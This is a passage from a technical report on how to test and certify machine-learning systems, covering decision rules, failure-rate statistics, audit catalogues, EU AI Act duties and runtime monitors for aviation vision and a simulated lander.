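ILAC expects the parties to agree on the decision rule before anyone takes a measurement, because a result can pass with a small guard band and fail with a larger one. The draft fixes only the limit in advance and leaves the decision rule open. ILAC also reasons that the recipient of a verdict bears the risk of error because the recipient specifies the rule. That reasoning doesn't hold when a developer sets the limit, picks the rule and tests its own product.

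A standard could instead limit the uncertainty directly. ILAC cites a rule for meters that measure liquids, which requires the uncertainty to be less than one fifth of the maximum permitted error. For an 8-point limit, the uncertainty would have to be below 1.6 points, which would take about 3,200 Austrian recordings alongside the 2,000 German ones. Simple acceptance would be much less risky with a test of that size.

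### How many trials a low failure rate needs

The draft's other two rules often involve small failure rates, and a test without a single failure doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. For 300 trials:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If the tester adds noise to 300 recordings and no transcript changes, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. With no failures in n recordings, the upper bound is about 3/n. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

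The tester could allow one failure and still show a failure rate below 1%, but would need 473 trials. It must choose between the two designs beforehand. If it plans 300 trials but extends the test to 473 when it sees one failure, a system with a true failure rate of 1% has nearly an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### Certifying one failure in a billion

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a much stricter certificate. A public authority fixes the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances the certificate will cover. The developer then shows that an upper bound on the system's failure rate is no higher than δ. The paper's example is a car's automatic emergency brake that has to recognise pedestrians, with δ set at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same limit as for critical aircraft functions.

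The tester starts with an image that the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. If these values follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the fitted curve gives the probability that an alteration causes an error. The tester repeats this for n images, averages the probabilities, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

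Levy and Perl count it as an advantage that the developer can calculate n in advance for a δ of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. The margin is √(ln(100) / 2n). Even if the average probability is zero, the margin must be no larger than δ, so

n = ln(100) / (2δ²) = 4.6 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million images per second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Counting failures directly and finding none would need far fewer trials.

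| Failure rate to rule out, with 99% confidence | Trials with no failures, by direct counting | Trials with no failures, by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 44 | 231 |
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

Hoeffding's inequality does so badly because its margin has to hold for any failure rate, including 50%, where results vary most. Levy and Perl acknowledge that its bounds are "notoriously conservative" and might deny certificates to safe models. At a limit of one failure in a billion, no model could earn a certificate. Direct counting is more realistic, but the developer would still need 4.6 billion independent images that represent real driving.

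The fitted curve can't replace the missing data either. An event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand altered copies can't show whether the curve is accurate that far out. In one check on a language model, where the values did not follow a normal distribution, the method estimated a robustness of 94.44% instead of the true 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

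The aviation figure is also a rate per hour, while the method estimates a probability per altered image, and a camera may take tens of thousands of images an hour. The method starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so a pedestrian the network misses in a clear photograph would not affect the certificate.

Levy and Perl present the emergency brake as a proof of concept and leave certification of a real system to future work. They also say that the certificate doesn't cover OOD inputs. A separate monitor would have to flag those, and the developer would need to test that monitor too. In the draft standard's terms, the proposal concerns in-domain robustness. Its more useful idea is to separate choosing the limit from taking the measurement.

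### Where a limit can come from

Levy and Perl argue that engineering alone can't determine an acceptable failure rate. They compare that rate to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society tolerates in exchange for mobility. They want a public authority to set the number after open debate, and report that no major jurisdiction has done so for AI. The draft standard leaves the choice to the organisation carrying out the assessment.

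Established safety standards are one possible source of limits, and Lohn collected their approximate failure rates in 2020. Aviation's levels ranged from one failure in a thousand hours to one in a billion, and the car industry's began at one in a million. For systems that operate only occasionally, a general industrial standard had four levels, from one failure in 10 uses to one in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the strictest of these four levels would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure.

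The car industry chooses a level based on how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. Unwanted braking can fall under the strictest level, while the failure of both rear lights falls under the least strict. These rates apply to whole functions, so a less reliable network may be acceptable if independent components can catch its mistakes. Lohn also notes that the aviation software standard rejects measuring software errors the way engineers measure random hardware failures. A developer who uses aviation's one-in-a-billion figure in a statistical test is therefore leaving out the methods the industry uses to justify it.

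Lohn proposed similar levels for OOD performance. Certifiers would define degrees such as "near-distribution" and "far OOD", estimate how often each occurs, and set a required performance for each. They could combine the levels using Levy and Perl's risk budget, which multiplies the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs and limits the total. Suppose 94% of recordings are ordinary, 5% are noisy and 1% are Austrian, and the recogniser fails on 1%, 10% and 30% of them. The total is 0.94 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.74%, which would meet a limit of 2%. But a limit on the total alone can hide a high failure rate in a rare condition, as it does here for Austrian users, who get a wrong transcript 30% of the time.

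A baseline system is easier to measure. If the recogniser already in use drops by 10 points, the buyer can require the new one to drop by less. This prevents a decline, but the limit will be too lenient if the old system was unsafe.

Comparing a system with people on the same material can show whether a drop in accuracy comes from the system or from difficult material. Lohn reports word error rates for Deep Speech 2, an early neural speech recogniser, and for people who transcribed the same recordings. Current systems are far better, but the comparison illustrates the method. The increases in error rate below are relative to clear recordings of people reading aloud.

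| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 error | Human error | Increase for Deep Speech 2 | Increase for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reading | 5.2% | 5.8% | – | – |
| Commonwealth accents | 14.9% | 8.2% | 9.7 points | 2.3 points |
| Indian accents | 22.9% | 22.2% | 17.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Real background noise | 21.6% | 11.8% | 16.4 points | 6.0 points |

With a fixed limit of 10 points, the system would pass on Commonwealth accents, where people had little trouble, and fail on Indian accents, where people did almost as badly as the system. A limit set 5 points above the human increase would reverse both verdicts. But this limit depends on who transcribes the speech. Listeners who knew Indian accents well would probably have made fewer errors, and the system might then have failed there too. Testers who use a limit based on human performance therefore have to record how they chose the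 listeners as well as the speakers.

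## Certification audits and the records they require

A developer who follows the draft ISO/IEC standard can set the limit, collect the data and judge the result without any outside check. In a certification audit, an outside auditor examines this work. TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection and certification company, has been developing an audit catalogue for machine learning with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019, and its auditors have used it on several AI systems in production. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes the current version. This white paper comes from the company and its partners, so it is not an independent account.

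A certificate means that a system meets the catalogue's requirements. The scheme isn't accredited, and its certificate doesn't replace the conformity assessment that EU law will require for high-risk systems.

### A domain that others can sample from

The catalogue requires a statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements, and a test on independently drawn samples. Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a system that detects paint scratches on metal parts. The domain definition must describe where and how the system will operate, which inputs are technically acceptable (for example, the size of the parts and the resolution of the photographs), and how to draw a sample for testing. An operational design domain usually covers the first two, and the sampling instructions add how often each condition should appear in the test.

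Suppose 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. In a simple random sample, a system could reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the sample contains equal numbers of both colours, 80% accuracy means that the system judges at least 60% of the red parts correctly. Either sample is valid, but a buyer needs to know which one the tester used to interpret "80% accurate".

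Developers derive the minimum requirements from the system's purpose, their legal obligations and a risk analysis, ideally before development starts. The system has to exceed each minimum by more than chance would explain. If the required accuracy is 90% and the system judges 94 of 100 parts correctly, the p-value is 0.117, so it fails at the usual 5% significance level. If it judges 188 of 200 parts correctly, the measured accuracy is still 94%, but the p-value is 0.032, so it passes.

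Like a guard band, this rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. A system with a true accuracy of 94% would fail the 200-part test about four times in ten. Schweighofer and colleagues base the significance level on how much risk the developers are willing to bear, which is questionable when a mistake would harm patients or drivers instead.

### Requirements for unfamiliar inputs

Schweighofer and colleagues define an input x as OOD if its probability density in the application domain, p(x), is at most some small number ε. Nobody knows p(x) for photographs, and density models are an unreliable substitute. The audit avoids this problem by testing the detector on named scenarios.

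The developer must define each OOD scenario much as it defined the application domain, and collect test data for that scenario. It chooses the alarm threshold on a validation set and measures the detector's performance on separate test data. The auditors examine the choice of detection method, the data, the evaluation and the fallback procedure that follows an alarm. The white paper does not prescribe a particular signal, threshold or detection rate.

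For the scratch detector, the scenarios might be an oily lens, an empty conveyor and a part of the wrong shape. If the developer requires a detection rate above 90% in each scenario and a false alarm rate below 5%, there are four requirements, and the catalogue requires the tester to limit the chance of any false pass across all four. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each test from 5% to 1.25%. With 100 photographs per scenario, the detector would then have to flag at least 97 in each scenario, instead of 96 without the correction.

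The correction is stricter than necessary for a single overall verdict. If the system must meet all four requirements for a certificate, a system that violates one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all four. The correction is useful if the developer also wants to advertise each result separately.

The catalogue also has requirements for uncertainty estimates, including a fallback when uncertainty is high. Testers have no true uncertainty to compare an estimate with, so they measure how well the estimate identifies wrong answers, identifies OOD inputs, or selects inputs that the system can safely handle. An estimate can do well on one task and badly on another, as maximum softmax probability did, so the tester should record in the audit report which task was used.

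Robustness in the catalogue means maintaining a certain level of performance when conditions deviate from the application domain. This corresponds to what ISO calls OOD robustness. It covers adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. The developer has to assess possible attacks and defences, then test the model with current attack methods.

#### Drift after release

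A deployed system also needs a signal that detects distribution shift. Schweighofer and colleagues use a neural network to reduce each input to a short list of features, then apply either Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction or a kernel-based test. They recommend combining these tests with performance measurements.

Their justification for monitoring inputs when labels are scarce is an inequality:

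|error before − error after| ≤ d(p, q)

Here p and q are the old and new input distributions, and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Suppose the share of red parts rises from 20% to 50% and nothing else changes. The distance is 0.3, so the error rate can rise by at most 30 percentage points. But if the system misjudges 1% of blue parts and 5% of red ones, its error rate rises only from 1.8% to 3.0%. The inequality shows that a small shift can't raise the error rate much, but it is little help in estimating the effect of a large one. It also assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, so it doesn't cover concept shift. After an alarm, the operator therefore has to check the system on recent labelled data.

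### What the auditors found

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical failures from their audits, but not how common each one is. Some developers defined the domain too loosely, for example by training and testing a system on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when they intended it for all of Europe. Others left out technical details of how the data were recorded. Some imitated operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real photographs, so neither the training nor the test included the real conditions. Experiments with artificial fog have the same limitation.

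Data leakage, in which a model gets information during training that it wouldn't have in real use, can make a test result look better than it should. Auditors found images from the same video in both the training and test sets. They also found that developers had normalised the data or selected features before splitting it.

In a well-known case outside the audits, an early version of a study on detecting pneumonia randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients into 80% for training and 20% for validation. Many patients had X-rays in both sets, so the model could recognise features of a patient instead of signs of the disease. If a patient had four X-rays and one was in the validation set, there was a 99% chance that at least one of the others was in the training set. The researchers later split the data by patient, and performance fell.

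Leakage can also come from how a data set was put together. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a bird-call classifier whose recordings of different species come from sources with different file formats. The classifier can learn the formats instead of the calls. An OOD test has the same weakness if all the unfamiliar recordings come from another source, because the detector may flag the format.

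The audits also found problems in how developers tested and operated their systems. Some test sets were too small, and some developers skipped statistical tests or based them on wrong assumptions. Others noticed systematic errors on unusual inputs but ignored them because the overall score looked good. Some tested the system as a whole but never its input checks separately, so nobody knew how well those checks worked. Some kept no log of when the fallback activated, which made errors hard to trace.

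### Inputs that nobody foresaw

A sampling recipe produces only the kinds of input its writers knew how to collect. Even a known condition can be missing from the sample if it is rare. If one part in 1,000 has a label stuck to it, a random sample of 200 parts has an 82% chance of containing none. The tester can deliberately collect more parts with labels, but only if someone has recognized that parts may have them.

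The catalogue's safeguards include an OOD detector and a fallback, which should limit the damage when a strange input appears, and monitoring, which should reveal lasting changes. For unclear cases, the scheme borrows the idea of the "average informed user" from product liability law. If the domain definition covers "red or blue parts", for example, whether it includes a part painted in both colours depends on how reasonably informed people would generally understand the text. This standard can settle whether an odd input belongs to the domain, but it doesn't help predict which odd inputs will turn up.

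Schweighofer and colleagues admit that performance tests alone can't establish whether a system is safe, so auditors also examine how its developers designed and built it. The researchers leave open how to tell whether the domain has changed or the original definition covered only part of it.

The main weakness is that the detector's own test also uses scenarios somebody foresaw. A detector that catches oily lenses and empty conveyors might miss a part that has been painted twice. Auditors could improve the test by keeping some scenarios secret from the developer. Lee and Kang's linear rule did much worse on an OOD data set withheld from its fitting, and secret scenarios could expose this kind of problem. They still wouldn't cover every surprise, but they would provide better evidence than scenarios the developer had prepared for.

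### When a certified model changes

The test result applies only to the exact model the auditors tested. If the developer retrains it to deal with drift, the new version needs its own test, and repeated tests make a lucky pass more likely.

Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to control this. In fixed sequence testing, every version is tested at the full 5% level, but no version can pass after the first failure. The fallback procedure divides the 5% among the planned versions, so a later version can still pass after an earlier one fails. For example, the developer might assign 2.5% to the first version, 1.5% to the second and 1% to the third. The second version is then tested at 4% if the first passes, because the first version's share carries over, and at 1.5% if the first fails.

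The developer must choose the shares before testing begins, which is difficult for a product that may need updates for ten years. Neither method helps if auditors reuse data that the developer used to tune a new version, so each version also needs fresh test data. Schweighofer and colleagues describe this part of their work as ongoing research.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties for high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification and decisions about promotion at work. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

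The duties cover systems on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under the 2026 regulation, AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety also falls outside the definition of a safety component, so the scratch detector would probably not count as high-risk unless its failure could endanger people.

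#### Accuracy and robustness

*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires a system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life. The provider, the company legally responsible for the system, must list the system's accuracy and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in itself or its environment, and a backup or fail-safe plan is one way to do this.

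Article 15 sets no numerical limit and doesn't mention OOD detection. A provider could reasonably use a detector to meet the resilience requirement, but the article doesn't specify how many OOD inputs the detector must catch. The Commission's task is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examine the gap between the Act's terms and those of machine learning research. They hope to inform the standards that will have to close that gap.

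#### Technical documentation

The list on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page requires the provider to describe its testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and the measures of accuracy and robustness, and to explain why the performance measures are appropriate. The provider must keep test logs, and the people responsible must date and sign every test report. The documentation must also cover the system's version, its foreseeable unintended outcomes, any changes planned in advance, and the plan for monitoring it after release.

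Small and medium-sized companies can supply this information on a simplified form, which conformity assessment bodies must accept. The form may save work, but it could omit details that another tester would need.

#### Logs of the system in use

The logging rule on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page covers a system's operation rather than its tests. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how it works. The Act lists in detail what to record only for remote biometric identification. That list includes the start and end of each use and the input data that led to a match.

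For other systems, the provider has to work out which data to log. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* guide links the requirement to drift detection and to unique identifiers for each data set and training run. For an OOD detector, it would make sense to log the signal, the alarm threshold, the model version and whether the fallback activated.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that a provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for a bank that waits years to learn whether a borrower repaid a loan, because the bank could not compare the outcome with inputs it had already deleted.

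### Standards and guidance still to come

European standards bodies are writing prEN 18229-2 to turn Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness into technical ones. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), the Serbian standards institute's entry, lists a comment period that closed on 6 January 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German entry, lists a draft edition for January 2027. The standard is therefore still a draft in December 2026, and following it doesn't yet give a provider a legal presumption that its system complies.

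ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, listed as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is a technical specification that applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI systems. Testers identify a system's risks and use them to choose the tests, which can include checks of data quality and of the model itself. The specification relies on the series' standard for test documentation, whose templates also work for AI. Following the specification is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

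It defines concept drift as a change over time in the statistical properties of input data that reduces a model's performance. Under this definition, fog that makes a sign reader less accurate is concept drift, but a new law that changes the meaning of an old sign is not. Schweighofer and colleagues use the term for a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, so they would count the law but not the fog. To avoid confusion, anyone who reports "no concept drift detected" should state which definition they used.

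The European standards are unfinished, but Spain's AI regulator has published a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025). It recommends that high-risk systems be able to detect when they are operating outside their intended domain, and that providers document their robustness measures and thresholds. The guide was last revised in December 2025, before the new application dates were set.

One of the guide's examples is a system that detects false reports. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each at random, and checks that the classification remains stable. The test is easy to repeat if the tester saves the word list and the random seed. However, a random replacement can change a report's meaning, so a different classification might be correct. The altered reports also stay close to the originals, so the test provides little evidence of how the system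 would handle a new kind of report. AESIA acknowledges that guarantees from such local tests apply only to the samples tested.

### Documenting, repeating and reproducing a test

The AI Act and the TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue treat three duties differently: documenting a test, being able to repeat it, and enabling others to repeat it. A provider that has fully documented a test may still be unable to repeat it, for instance because it has deleted the model. If the data are confidential, the provider may be the only one able to repeat the test.

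| Duty | EU AI Act | TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Document the test | Annex IV requires procedures, data characteristics, measures, test logs and signed reports | Developers must document every phase of development |
| Be able to repeat it | Articles 12 and 15 and Annexes IV and VII contain no explicit duty | Data preparation and training must be reproducible |
| Let someone else reproduce it | Annex VII gives an assessment body access to data and, as a last resort, the model | The domain definition must allow a third party to repeat the evaluation |

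Annex IV requires the "main characteristics" of the test data but does not mention the exact images, the random seed or the alarm threshold. Repeated benchmark experiments have shown that such details can change the result. A provider could therefore meet the documentation requirement with a report that lacks the detail needed to repeat the test. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 and the ISO/IEC draft on robustness also cover documentation, but a completed template cannot replace the saved model and data.

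#### Access to confidential data and models

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the rules for when a notified body, an organisation officially designated to assess conformity, examines a system. Where relevant and necessary, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, including through remote tools. Remote access could let it examine a hospital's X-rays without copying them. The body can demand further evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. A provider that can't rerun its earlier tests may find it hard to answer the body's questions.

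The notified body can access the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways to check the system and then submitted a reasoned request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. For many uses in Annex III, including decisions about promotion at work, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. Annex VII gives customers and independent laboratories no access.

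Under the 2026 regulation, when a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give that company documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

The access a tester needs depends on the detector. A tester can recompute the maximum softmax probability through an interface that returns the classifier's probabilities. Recomputing a Mahalanobis signal requires the network's internal features, the average features for each class and the covariance matrix. If the provider keeps these secret, the tester can check which inputs the detector flags but not how it calculates the signal.

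The TÜV AUSTRIA approach avoids some of these restrictions because another laboratory can follow the sampling instructions and collect new data. That laboratory needs to run the system but doesn't need the original photographs or the model's parameters. The two results will differ by chance, though. If the true accuracy is 94% and each laboratory tests 200 parts, their measurements will usually agree to within about 5 percentage points. One laboratory could report 94% and the other 90% without either having made a mistake, but only the first result would meet a requirement of more than 90% accuracy.

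## Alarms in aircraft vision and simulated control

An aircraft keeps moving while someone checks an alarm, whereas a factory can stop its conveyor belt. An alarm that comes too late can therefore be as bad as no alarm, so tests of aircraft systems have to measure delay as well as detection and false alarm rates.

### An OOD monitor in an aircraft's safety assessment

In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software, studied a camera system for detecting nearby aircraft. Unlike existing collision-avoidance equipment, the system doesn't need compatible equipment in the other aircraft. A neural network draws boxes around the aircraft it finds in each image. Conventional software then links the boxes from successive images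 into tracks and sends these to the pilot or, in a fully autonomous aircraft, to the flight computer.

The OOD monitor checks that images captured in flight come from the same distribution as the test images, because the network's measured error rate applies only to that distribution. The simplest version compares altitude, speed, location and time of day with the operational design domain, which here covers only daytime flight at least 300 feet above the ground. A monitor can also measure brightness, contrast and other image properties. It should measure these separately in each part of the image, because glare in one corner can hide an aircraft while the average brightness stays normal. A more complex monitor uses a neural network to reduce each image to a short list of features and compares those with the reference data.

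All these checks discard information. If the brightness values have the wrong distribution, the images do too, but the images can also have the wrong distribution when brightness is normal. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to estimate the probability that OOD data get past the monitor. The public version of their report omits the fault tree, the diagram that would combine this probability with other possible failures.

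Cima and colleagues also reject the popular shortcut of treating the network as an untrusted black box and relying on a simple, trusted monitor that switches to a backup. This can work for a taxiing aircraft, which can brake, although stopping on a runway may be dangerous. A safe backup is harder to define in the air. The monitor may also need to be as complex as the system it supervises, because it has to find an aircraft itself to recognise that the network has missed it. Even a perfect monitor only detects failures and does not make them rarer. They conclude that the network, the tracking software and the OOD monitor together need a high level of assurance.

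### What an alarm changes

The safety assessment rates each failure's consequences as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The table gives the ratings for a complete loss of traffic detection.

| Failure | Pilot on board | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| With a warning, no conflicting traffic | Minor | Minor |
| With a warning, conflicting traffic | Minor | Hazardous |
| Without a warning, no conflicting traffic | Major | Hazardous |
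| Without a warning, conflicting traffic | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

When another aircraft is on a collision course, a warning lowers the severity rating from hazardous to minor for a piloted aircraft, but only from catastrophic to hazardous for an autonomous one, which has lost its means of avoiding the collision and has no pilot to look out of the window. The piloted ratings are based on the crew watching for traffic as carefully as they would without the system, which may be optimistic once they have used a reliable system for months.

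Cima and colleagues also rate the severity of false alerts. The system should switch itself off below 300 feet, where traffic on the ground could trigger false alerts. They rate a failure to switch off as major because the alerts would distract the crew during take-off or landing. A false alert at those times can therefore be worse than an announced loss of the whole system in cruise, which they rate as minor.

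Missed, late and false OOD alarms each add to an aircraft's overall risk. Suppose, for example, that an autonomous aircraft meets conflicting traffic once in 1,000 flight hours on average, and enters an OOD condition equally often. Each OOD condition lasts an hour and makes the camera system useless. The monitor misses 5% of these conditions and flags the rest 36 seconds late. It also raises a false alarm every ten hours, which switches the camera system off for a minute.

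| Cause | Share of flight time affected | Conflicting traffic during that time | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | 0.005% | Once in 20 million hours | Catastrophic |
| Late alarms, before the warning | 0.00095% | Once in 105 million hours | Catastrophic |
| False alarms | 0.17% | Once in 600,000 hours | Hazardous |

If the limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours, missed alarms alone exceed it by a factor of 50, and late alarms by a factor of almost ten. Even a monitor that caught every OOD condition would need to do so in under four seconds. False alarms leave the aircraft without traffic detection far more often than missed alarms do, although they at least notify the flight computer. After a correct alarm, the camera system is also unusable until the condition ends. Unlike a better alarm threshold, a second source of traffic data would reduce the risk in all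 these cases.

### What EASA asks of monitoring

EASA's most detailed AI guidance is a concept paper. EASA describes the second issue, from March 2024, as usable objectives but not yet definitive guidance. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) summarises the certification guidance on monitoring as a duty to supervise the environmental conditions during operation and a duty to check that they match the training distribution. The EASA and Daedalean monitor would do both.

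In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, where there may be no one to respond to an alarm.

EASA's formal rulemaking on AI began with NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on logging, accuracy and robustness. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). The proposal is the first of two, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the second was planned for 2026.

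In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions an authority could ask an applicant. One is how the applicant will detect and manage data drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Others concern how people will handle alerts and whether their expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The questions are sensible but include no numerical limits, so the applicant has to propose a detection rate, a false alarm rate and a maximum delay, and defend them in the safety assessment.

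### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured what monitors add to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They compared three:

- The design-domain monitor uses position and attitude data, such as an aircraft could get from satellite navigation and motion sensors, to check whether the aircraft is on a normal approach. For example, it must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and bank by no more than 10 degrees.
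- The OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any value is more extreme than a cutoff learned from the training images, such as the outermost 1%.
- The model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network is making a mistake. It records the range of the network's features when it correctly finds a runway, and rejects a detection whose features fall outside those ranges.

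Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input. Under their definition, maximum softmax probability and feature distances would be model-scope monitors, because an unusual value could come from the image or the network.

The images came from LARD, a public runway dataset. Of its 12,212 synthetic training images, 64% met the limits of the landing approach, and the researchers discarded the rest. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used five other runways for validation. Splitting by runway prevented the kind of leakage that auditors have found in other systems. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways.

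They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or placed its box too inaccurately. Each result is a share of all the test images:

- Safety gain is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor rejected the image.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor accepted the image.
- Availability cost is the share on which the network was right but the monitor rejected the image.

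The last column below follows from the others. It is the network's error rate on the images that the monitor accepts.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
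| Design domain and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors. Their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but monitors that rejected images at random would show much the same pattern. The OOD monitor rejected 20% of the images the network got wrong and 19% of those it got right, so it was hardly better than chance on these images. Adding it to the other two monitors raised the availability cost by more than 10 points and left the error rate among accepted images about the same.

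The design-domain monitor did little better by this measure, but it is meant to reject images from conditions where correct answers are not guaranteed, even if the network's answer happens to be right.

#### Fog, blur and noise

The OOD monitor was meant for unusual images, so the researchers also altered the test images with fog, noise, brightness changes and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. These results show the share of images each monitor rejected, both among those the model got wrong and among those it got right.

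| Alteration | Network wrong | OOD monitor: wrong / correct images rejected | Model-scope monitor: wrong / correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, strongest | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Noise, strongest | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The OOD monitor detected thick fog and noise very well, but it couldn't predict which of those images the network would get wrong. It also missed most of the errors caused by medium frosted blur.

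On noisy images, the model-scope monitor rejected 46% of the correct results and only 6% of the wrong ones, the opposite of what it should do. This is probably because it checks the features of each runway the network finds, so it has nothing to check when the network finds none. A runway should always be in view during a normal approach, so a simple rule could cover this gap by triggering an alarm whenever the network finds no runway.

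Dario and colleagues consider the OOD monitor's large loss of availability on such images acceptable because the images are rare. Their written design domain also excludes fog, so rejecting a foggy image is arguably correct even when the network finds the runway. Still, they conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in a safety-critical system.

#### From images to approaches

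The study scored each image separately, so it doesn't show how often a pilot would get an alarm or how late it would come. At 120 knots, an aircraft covers the last three nautical miles in 90 seconds. If the monitor checks one image a second and has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, 99% of approaches will have at least one false alarm. Requiring three flagged images in a row would reduce that to about 1%, but would delay every alarm by at least two seconds.

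Errors on successive images aren't independent. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which a tiny change to the image may correct, from errors in conditions that were rare in the training data, which tend to persist. Raising an alarm only after several images are flagged removes isolated false alarms, but not those caused by an unusually bright runway that stays in view for the whole approach. Testers therefore need recordings of complete approaches and must count alarms per approach or per hour.

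### Faults in a simulated lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested detectors on sequences in which a fault begins at a known time. They used LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a program, called a policy, fires engines to land a spacecraft. At each step, the policy receives eight numbers, including the lander's position, speed and tilt, and chooses one of four engine actions. The policy had learned to land reliably through reinforcement learning and did not change during the tests.

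Each run had up to 500 steps. The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs, then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults, all of which began at step 166. They added five of the faults to recordings of normal flights: sensor noise, missing readings, shuffled readings, a sudden change in the range of readings, and delayed readings.

The other four had to happen during the flight because they change how the lander moves, and therefore the policy's next observations and actions. In one, an engine command sticks. Another, "dynamics scaling", makes every movement larger than it should be. A third applies this scaling only when the policy fires the main engine, and the last introduces it gradually over 200 steps.

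#### Why the time step matters

A lander behaves differently near the ground than high above it, so a detector's signals can rise during a normal flight. A score that compares the signals before and after a fault begins can therefore include changes the fault didn't cause.

Suppose a detector gives signals of 1 and 2 early in every flight and 5 and 6 late in every flight, whether or not there is a fault. If a fault starts halfway through, every signal after it is higher than every signal before it, so the AUROC is 1, even though the detector is useless because its signals depend only on how much time has passed.

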